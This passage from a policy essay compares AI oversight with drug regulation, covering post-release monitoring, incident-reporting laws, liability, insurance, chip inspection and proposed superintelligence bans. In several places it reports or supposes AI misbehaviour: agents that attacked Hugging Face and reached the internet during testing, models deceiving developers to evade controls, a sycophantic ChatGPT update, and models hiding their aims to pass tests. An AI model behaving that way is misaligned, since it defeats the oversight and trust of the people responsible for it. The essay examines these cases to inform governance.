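People who think loss of control could end in extinction will see this as a strong argument for licensing, because the other designs treat the test results as conclusive. People who think the danger is speculative can see it as an argument against licensing, because an agency would be keeping a useful product off the market over something nobody has seen, even though the product passed every test anyone could devise. If the model is safe, they are right that the agency is blocking it needlessly, and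 the agency might never find out.

The agency would face the same choice with almost every capable model. A statute could give it an alternative to refusing them all, such as letting the developer use the model internally for three months, on one isolated system, with a named official who can shut the model off. The developer would have to explain beforehand what new evidence the three months would produce, because another record without incidents would add very little.

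## Monitoring, withdrawal and compensation after release

A regulator that lets a developer use a model on a small scale has to keep monitoring the model and be able to reverse its decision. Drug regulators have a lot of experience with this, because trials miss many of a drug's dangers.

### What the FDA does after approval

A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the FDA within 15 days, even if nobody knows whether the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can send reports too, and the agency searches insurance and hospital records. The FDA can seek a new label or withdraw a drug, and it can also restrict who gets it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey had once kept off the US market, for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register before supplying it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception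 and take regular pregnancy tests.

The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed them for a median of 11.7 years. About 32% had a significant safety problem after approval, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). The researchers counted 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a label), 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The first problem took a median of 4.2 years to emerge. A company that released an AI model every two months would release about 25 in that time.

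Nearly all the drugs stayed on sale with better warnings, so this doesn't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that problems were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. That supports Daniel Carpenter's disputed finding about the effect of deadlines. Problems were also more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) later had a safety action, though it counted milder label changes that Downing's study left out.

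Companies have been slow to finish the follow-up studies that the FDA requires. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, found that about five years after drugs were approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 required studies (31%). MedShadow's *Many required postmarketing studies new drugs never completed* reports a later analysis of 614 studies that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had finished 54% of them and had not started about 20%.

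The record may have improved. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials*, reports on research that found companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials (86%) for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But those 88 trials covered 370 drugs, whereas Moore and Furberg found 85 studies for a single year's approvals, so the newer figure probably covers a narrower group of studies. Missing studies matter because about half of the required studies completed in the 2014 fiscal year led to a label change or other safety measure, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department.

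The painkiller Vioxx shows how long a common injury can go unrecognised. The FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients the next year, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. In 2004 a trial against a placebo found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

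Reports from doctors could not easily have settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, because older people often have them anyway. Such reports work best for rare and distinctive injuries, like the limb defects that thalidomide caused. An AI model that slightly increased fraud or depression would be more like Vioxx, and regulators would need a comparison group to notice the increase.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

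How well these tools work for AI depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the model on its own computers (a hosted model) or publishes the weights.

| Tool | Medicine | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | Companies must send them; doctors and patients may | Developer can also search its records of use | Developer sees little of how people use the model |
| Further studies | Trials and patient records | Developer can give two versions to randomly chosen users and compare | Researchers can study the model, but not most of its use |
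| Warnings and changes | New label | Developer can change the model for everyone | Users can ignore the corrected version |
| Restricted distribution | Registered doctors and pharmacies | Accounts for vetted customers only | None once copies spread |
| Withdrawal | Pharmacies stop selling it; some patients keep pills | Developer can switch it off within hours | Nobody can collect the copies |

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and began removing it within days. But withdrawal is harder once people depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced an older model that August, so many users complained that it soon brought the model back. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks relied on would do immediate harm, so a regulator would hesitate unless the evidence was strong.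 It could reduce this problem by requiring such users to keep a substitute ready.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. A regulator therefore has more reason to examine the model before release. Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* argues that losing these controls makes the pharmaceutical approach the wrong one for AI. That conclusion goes too far, because the argument is about what happens after release.

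Open models also help people defend themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze more than 17,000 log entries, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Many technology companies, including OpenAI, then signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but that some abilities may help attackers more than defenders. He said thorough tests before release should settle the matter.

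A regulator could require separate permission to publish a model's weights. The developer would first host the model for some months and report what had gone wrong. This would reveal ordinary misuse, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

Keeping a model hosted doesn't fully contain its abilities, because other developers can train their own models on its answers, a technique called "distillation". Fast Company reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Models trained this way could have some, though not all, of Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and switching Claude off would not affect them. Hosting still slows copying, because developers can look for suspicious accounts and limit how much each one collects.

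### Reporting incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

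California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers fifteen days to report a safety incident, or one day if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A drug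 company, by contrast, must report a suspicious death before anyone has established its cause.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act's duties generally apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear what a company must report about a model it uses only internally.

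These laws have so far given the public very little information. California keeps individual reports confidential, and it does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU law does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 came from the companies involved and from investigators those companies let in. Officials may have learned more, but outside researchers cannot search the reports for patterns.

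In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend its AI safety law by requiring developers to monitor models, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that California will need fuller reports of serious incidents. It defends the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules. That makes the law's narrow definition of an incident a bigger problem, because near misses are the evidence that later policy would need most.

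### Whether small failures come first

Every tool in the table works only if someone notices a problem and can still act on it. Nobody could do either after an extinction, and a developer might have nothing to switch off if its model had already escaped its control. Correction after release therefore can't be the main safeguard against extinction unless a smaller failure happens first.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to trust and adopt new tools. Before a company let a system run something important, the system would have to prove reliable at less important work, where its faults would usually show up. They also doubt that making a model safe can prevent misuse, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information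 about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They think the recipient's email system is a better place to stop the fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing failures and recovering from them. They want governments to collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and strengthen existing defences, such as the checks that laboratories make before selling synthetic DNA. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' models and be exposed to the same faults.

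Much of this is worth doing whoever is right about extinction. Better-secured computers would give an escaping model fewer places to go, and faster vaccine production would help against an engineered disease whether or not AI had helped to make it. The disagreement is about whether these measures are enough, and it depends on a fact nobody yet knows: **whether a failure that could cause extinction would follow smaller failures with the same cause, early enough for people to respond.**

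Suppose a type of model has a 10% chance each month of failing in a small, visible way and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The small failure will come first about 99% of the time (10 ÷ 10.1). Even if people respond properly to only half of the small failures, they will respond to one before the disaster about 98% of the time. But if the model hides its faults and the monthly chance of a visible failure falls to 0.1%, a small failure will come first only half the time.

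The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed visibly, and companies then tightened their controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models in testing were reaching the internet, and the attack still happened in July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response. These agents also did little to hide what they were doing, so the incident provides little evidence about models that would.

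The claim that companies will adopt AI slowly is also weakest for AI companies' use of models in their own research, which may be the most dangerous use. A hospital may take years to trust a new model, but an AI company can start using one for research the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that developers still have to check the work, and that a model confined to a laboratory can affect the world less than one that runs a power grid.

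### Why lawsuits are a weak deterrent to catastrophe

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even where no regulator is watching. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. That was roughly two years' sales of the drug, so a company that expected to pay that much would have had a strong reason to investigate the drug's link to heart attacks sooner.

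No court could award damages after an extinction. Even a disaster that most people survived could cost far more than the company responsible was worth. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion faces a 1% chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $10 billion. The precaution is worth $500 billion to society (0.5% of $100 trillion). But the company can lose only what it owns, so the precaution saves it just $2.5 billion in expected damages, and it does better by not spending the money. Its executives have some reason to be careful because the disaster would affect them too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

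California considered relying more on lawsuits, but the law it passed, SB 53, was weaker. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law's backers traded away provisions on safety and liability, and that the technology industry had lobbied against stricter rules. The largest penalty under the law is $1 million per violation.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would make it compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them even when the company's conduct was neither.

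Suppose a company's release of a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If each of the world's 8.2 billion lives is worth $1 million, a lower figure than American regulators use, the expected harm is $8.2 billion. If such a release has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss, a court would have to charge $82 billion for it to make the company bear the full expected cost (8.2 ÷ 0.1).

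Liability is attractive because nobody has to prove beforehand that a model is dangerous, and a company that knows more than its regulator has a reason to use what it knows. But the damages depend on two probabilities that a jury would have no good way to estimate. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the right sum would be $82 million. Weil could answer that a rough estimate is better than charging nothing for extinction risk, as happens now.

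American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times that would be $90 million, and the example requires about 900 times as much. Legislators might be able to impose a special charge instead, but it would probably face a legal challenge too.

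The proposal could also discourage companies from reporting near misses, since a report might lead to an $82 billion bill. Aviation deals with a milder version of this problem by protecting pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their unintentional mistakes. An AI law could reduce the charge for developers that report incidents quickly and increase it for those that hide them.

Weil's scheme depends above all on near misses. If dangerous models cause frequent small accidents, courts can charge for the larger risk before it happens, but they cannot do so if the first visible failure causes extinction. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, his therefore depends on whether small accidents will come first, which is unknown, although he takes the risk of extinction much more seriously than they do.

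### Requiring insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the model first and charge careless companies more. A developer that could not find an insurer could not release its model, so insurance could work rather like private approval.

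American nuclear power already has something similar. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes. Together they could pay about $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any costs beyond that. This gives operators a reason to watch one another, but it limits what they owe, so the public would bear most of the cost of a very large accident.

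Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. They also rely on accidents happening independently, but one fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, which is why some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance works even less well for extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for it, and so a company that cared only about profit would charge nothing to cover it.

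In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that the government cover such risks and charge developers a compulsory fee based on experts' estimates. The fee would not compensate anyone for extinction. It would work as a tax on risk, which developers could lower by making their models safer, and the government could spend the money on safety research. The government could charge it without waiting for a near miss, but its accuracy would depend on the estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless. The fee also would not stop a developer who could afford it from releasing a model that no government should allow.

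### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, use a mathematical model to determine when a government should combine these tools. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The company first pays to test it, and the results raise or lower the estimated chance that it is good. If that chance falls far enough, the company abandons the product, and if it rises far enough, the product goes on sale. Sales produce more evidence, and the product comes off the market if the chance drops below another threshold.

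Suppose that a good product benefits society by $10 million a month and a bad one costs society $20 million a month. Looking only at the coming month, society should keep the product on sale if the chance that it is good is above two-thirds. The best threshold for withdrawal is somewhat lower, because keeping the product on sale also provides information about whether it is good.

Without regulation, the company earns $6 million a month whether the product is good or bad, so it sells the product immediately and never withdraws it. If a court makes it bear the full $20 million loss from a bad product, it becomes too cautious, because it receives only $6 million of the $10 million society gains from a good one. Limiting its loss to $12 million makes both its gain and its loss 60% of society's, so it withdraws the product at the right time. But it still does too little testing before release,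 because it pays for all the tests and receives only 60% of the benefit.

The best combination depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the company:

- **If the company keeps all of it**, full liability is enough by itself.
- **If others get a small share**, the three tools complement each other. The regulator can set the right thresholds for approval and withdrawal, but a company that is not liable for harm will spend too long testing poor products in the hope of approval. Some liability corrects this.
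- **If others get a large share**, liability discourages research that society needs. The government should remove it, and should also make approval and withdrawal more lenient than would otherwise be best.

In the United States, whether FDA approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits depends on the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval protects the makers of certain medical devices from many lawsuits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it refused to give drug makers similar protection over their warning labels. An AI approval law would need to settle explicitly whether approval protects developers, since they would ask for protection in return for submitting to review.

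Opponents of strict AI regulation could cite the model. If AI speeds up medicine and science, developers will capture only a small part of its value, which in the model favours lenient approval and no liability. But the model assumes that withdrawing a product stops the harm and that a company can pay what it owes. Henry and colleagues note that when the harm comes all at once, liability no longer leads the company to withdraw the product afterwards, so the regulator has to force the withdrawal. Forced withdrawal would also be useless after an extinction, so approval is the only one of the three tools that could have worked.

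How hard a decision is to undo matters as much as the size of the benefit. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies decisions where the best information arrives only after an activity starts and stopping it is costly. A government could be fairly lenient about a hosted model whose worst likely failures are fraud and bad advice, because it could withdraw the model and the victims could sue. It would have much less reason to be lenient about publishing the same model's weights, and even less about running a model that might prevent anyone from switching it off.

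## Covering other countries, and banning what cannot be shown safe

An agency can refuse or withdraw a model only in its own country. Drug regulators have the same limit and manage without a world regulator, but that depends on features of drugs that dangerous AI may not share.

### Why medicine has no world regulator

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide protected most American families even while other countries sold it, because a pill taken in Germany could not injure a baby in the United States. Antibiotics are one exception, since careless prescribing in one country can lead to resistant bacteria that spread to countries where doctors were careful. But for most drugs, when a government regulates well, its own people get most of the benefit.

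Drug companies also want to sell in rich countries. A foreign firm has to meet the same FDA standard as an American one to sell in the United States, and once a firm has paid for the trials the FDA requires, it can use the results in its applications elsewhere.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe tightened its drug rules, when it could have relaxed them to compete for companies. European regulators long accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer benefits and risks, let companies summarise their data instead of reporting it in full, and approved drugs more easily. Europe then moved towards the stricter American system, and many observers now think it is the stricter of the two. Since 1990, regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States have agreed on common technical rules so that a firm need not repeat the same tests for each agency, though each agency still makes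 its own decisions.

This is good evidence that strict rules can spread without a treaty. But it took decades, and the thalidomide disaster had given Europeans a strong reason to tighten their laws. Some AI institutions have spread faster. After Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the United States, Japan and Canada created similar bodies. But those bodies study and test models, which is much easier to copy than the power to veto them. Carpenter and Ezell also see a drawback in making every country's rules identical, since governments learn by watching others try something different.

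### When one country's mistake is enough

If a system could cause extinction, one country's refusal would protect nobody if another country approved it. Suppose ten countries could each build the same fatal system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Countries could reduce it by sharing evidence and agreeing to stop whenever one of them raised a serious objection, but then the most cautious country could hold back all the others.

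Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common rules matter far more for AI than for medicine. They also expect countries with light rules that cost little to follow to attract laboratories and data centres. Such a country would get the investment but expose the whole world to the danger.

Large markets would still influence some developers. A French or Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to obey an American approval law. The law would have much less influence on a foreign company that wanted a model only for its own research, and none on a foreign army.

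Governments can also use the supply of chips as leverage, because companies in a few countries make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened the limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. But China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has some years to trade access to chips for an agreement, though restrictions also give China more reason to catch up.

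### Inspectors on the atomic model

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and limit how companies used them.

The real IAEA does less than this. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. The agency's inspectors use accounting records, cameras, seals and samples to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

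Nuclear inspection works because inspectors have a material to count, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the chip. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check what chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would check whether that run could have produced the snapshots.

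Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a country has a million chips and uses 25,000 of them for a secret run, a random sample of about 120 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 25,000. But no sample can include a chip that isn't on the register, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

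Catching a violation also doesn't end it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries have since relied on deterring North Korea from using its weapons, which they could not do with an AI system that nobody controlled. AI inspectors would therefore need to catch a violation early enough for somebody to stop it.

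### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes to certify countries instead of companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards and audit whether each government enforced them on its developers. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. This would put the same kind of pressure on governments that large markets put on drug companies.

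Aviation regulators already have a way to influence safety in other countries. The United States checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. The penalty fell on companies that could lobby their own government to fix the problem, and American officials did not have to inspect every Mexican plane.

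Trade limits would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft, because an aircraft has a flag and a registration number, while a shirt designed with an uncertified model looks like any other shirt. Members might also be unwilling to refuse imports from an economy as large as China's, because doing so would hurt their own consumers and firms. The proposal covers only civilian AI, since governments are unlikely to let foreigners audit their weapons. A certified country could therefore train a dangerous model for its army and keep its certificate.

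### One laboratory for everybody

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool their money for particle physics. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different plans. In the mildest, governments share a laboratory, perhaps only for safety research, and companies keep developing AI as before. That might produce useful research, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

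Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a much stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of MAGIC's work. With no rivals, MAGIC could delay a project for years without the risk that someone else would finish first.

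The world already treats smallpox a little like this. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have been allowed to keep the live virus, and a World Health Organization committee reviews their research on it. But there are still two laboratories rather than one, even though hardly anyone can make money from smallpox.

| Design | What somebody has to verify | Who enforces it | What a defector gains |
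|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Where the chips are and what they have trained | National governments, and a body like the Security Council | A lead over everyone who complied, if it hides its chips or can live with sanctions |
| Certified countries | Whether each government enforces the minimum standards | Other members, by refusing trade | Faster and cheaper development, minus the lost trade |
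| Shared laboratory without a ban | Nothing outside the laboratory | Nobody | Nothing, since everyone may build what they like |
| MAGIC | That nobody else is training advanced models | Each member on its own territory, with pressure on countries outside | Possibly the only advanced AI outside the laboratory |

A country that defects gains most under MAGIC, because the other countries have given up their own projects. The consortium's own system might help members respond, but only if it was more advanced than the defector's and safe to use.

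### Banning superintelligence until certain conditions are met

Each of these bodies would need a rule for cases where nobody can show that a system is safe. One such rule is a conditional prohibition, which bans building a kind of system until stated conditions of safety are met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories have very different politics and include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

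The one-sentence statement leaves the details to others. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied many of them the next month in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law applies, and would monitor somewhat smaller ones. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

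Setting the number as low as 16 chips gives inspectors a margin. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so someone who kept a few in a basement could not do much with them.

The margin would shrink as training became more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that needs 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. The draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, because someone might work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without the electricity use that lets inspectors find a data centre.

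The draft treaty would keep the ban until AI development could proceed without the risk of extinction and other disasters. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

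### Whether a ban is like drug regulation

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan. In the podcast transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), Tegmark argues that he is only asking for what other industries accept. A company that wants to sell a medicine or an aircraft has to satisfy independent experts that the product is safe enough, and he would treat superintelligence the same way.

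Ball objected that a ban would have to define superintelligence and would probably prohibit useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law could instead list what developers had to demonstrate, including that they could keep a very powerful system under control. He said an "FDA for AI" would reject any developer who could not demonstrate these things. Ball answered that this was a licensing system rather than a ban.

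In practice the two can amount to the same thing, because a drug stays off the market indefinitely if no company can produce the evidence the FDA requires. But with investigational permission, a company may still make the drug and test it on volunteers, whereas the statement calls for a ban on development itself. Ball argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by thinking about it, and would have to build at least large parts of it in a restricted setting. Rules like those for drugs would let them apply for permission to do that.

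American drug regulation sometimes rules out the trial as well. In January 2003 the FDA halted a group of gene therapy trials after a second child in a similar French trial developed an illness like leukaemia, and later let trials restart. In 2015 Congress barred the agency from considering trials involving human embryos created with heritable genetic changes, and it has repeatedly renewed that rule. Such changes could pass to people who never agreed to take part, much as an escaped AI system could harm people who had nothing to do with it. The embryo rule is probably the closest thing in drug law to a ban on superintelligence, and it includes no standard of evidence for lifting it.

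Tegmark's other comparisons suit his case better than medicines do. A company has to show that the risk of a meltdown is very low before it may start building a nuclear reactor, and Tegmark gives the limit as one meltdown in 10,000 years. He also compares AI systems that improve AI to gain-of-function research on viruses. The ban is consistent with how governments treat reactors and dangerous viruses, but considerably stricter than how they treat drugs.

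Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown because they know how pumps and valves fail. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet detailed standards, such as those for the composition of a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable knowledge or standards for controlling superintelligence. Ball expects people to develop the standards over a decade or more, through experience with less powerful systems. Tegmark thinks superintelligence might arrive first, and that learning from mistakes is not a good method when even one mistake would be unacceptable.

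Ball and Tegmark ended closer on policy than their opening statements suggested. Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, the results would not worry him much, though he would not support such a law. He was more worried about a panel of interest groups that could block a model because it might cost people their jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the US government.

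Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if governments impose no requirements. They were estimating slightly different events, but that explains very little of the gap.

### Countries that do not join

Ball doubted that enough countries would join a ban, and thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down alone. Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic and military power, and a country can win it with AI tools it controls. The other, which he called a "suicide race", is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He was confident that China's leaders would not let a company build something that might overthrow them.

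As evidence for this, Tegmark cited Elon Musk's account of warning Chinese officials in the spring of 2023, and said China introduced its first AI rules within a month. This evidence is weak, because China had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and published draft rules on generative AI before Musk visited Beijing at the end of May 2023. But Tegmark's point about motives doesn't depend on the story, because a government that wants to survive has no reason to build a system it expects to lose control of.

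That helps only if the government thinks losing control is likely enough. Suppose it values being the only country with superintelligence at 10 and losing control at −100. It would then expect to gain from building superintelligence if it put the risk below about 9% (10 ÷ 110). A government that agreed with Ball about the risk would build it, and one that agreed with Tegmark would hold back even without a treaty.

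A government that is sure another country will build the system anyway may decide to build it too, however high it thinks the risk is, because holding back would not avoid the danger. Inspection can solve that problem by showing each side that the other has stopped. If a government thinks the risk is tiny, inspection can do little except make its cheating more likely to fail.

### Who would hold the power

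Ball also worries that a ban would leave a single approved group doing all the research, perhaps a cartel of governments. The future he fears most is tyranny rather than extinction. A few people would control the technology, a protected middle class would live off it, and everybody else would have very little power. He thinks licensing makes such a tyranny more likely.

Tegmark fears something similar from an unregulated race, which he says could leave most people dependent on handouts from a government or a technology company. Ball's criticism is strongest against MAGIC, since one institution would own the world's only advanced AI. Under the draft treaty, nobody could rule with superintelligence because nobody would have it. But the officials who searched data centres and decided which research was too dangerous would still have considerable power.

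A joint laboratory could require several governments to agree before anyone ran its most powerful system. That would make it harder for one member to take over, as long as the members stayed on good terms. But such partnerships can break down, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Russian physicists could take home what they had learned without endangering anybody, but researchers who left an AI consortium might know enough to start a rival.

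### How a ban could end

A ban that lasts until scientists agree that a system is safe can end only if they have some way to establish its safety. If Michael Cohen and his colleagues are right that a capable planning agent could pass any test of its behaviour, more behavioural tests would never settle the question. Scientists would need either a reliable way to see what a system is aiming at or a design that has no long-term aims, and nobody knows how long either would take to develop.

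The statement also does not define who counts as a scientist or specify how many must agree. If 70% of researchers thought a system was safe and 30% thought it would kill everyone, the two sides would disagree about whether that was a broad consensus as well. Public support could fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as unemployment. Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. He compared the statement to early support for banning child pornography, before anyone had worked out the legal definitions. This is a fair defence of a petition, but nobody intended to lift the ban on child pornography, so its drafters never had to decide what would end it.

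Biologists have lifted a conditional ban before. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, while a few kinds should wait. They relied on precautions, including weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, rather than on proof that the work was safe.

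Governments could end a ban on superintelligence in similar steps, allowing slightly more capable systems each time developers showed they could contain the last ones. But containing one system would be weak evidence that developers could contain the next if the next could hide its aims. The biologists also had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and most of them depended on public grants, so their funders could enforce the rules.

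### What a ban would cost

Ball imagined a system that solves the open problems in mathematics, writes better code than any person and does a century of science in a decade. He expected something like it by about 2030. He did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, and he worried that a ban would stop it. Tegmark replied that people could get most of the benefits from tools they control, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He would rather have safe superintelligence in 20 years than uncontrolled superintelligence in three.

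That is a good answer for specialised tools, but a limit on computing power does not distinguish them from general ones. ESM3, a model of proteins released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so a model like it would need an exemption from the draft treaty.

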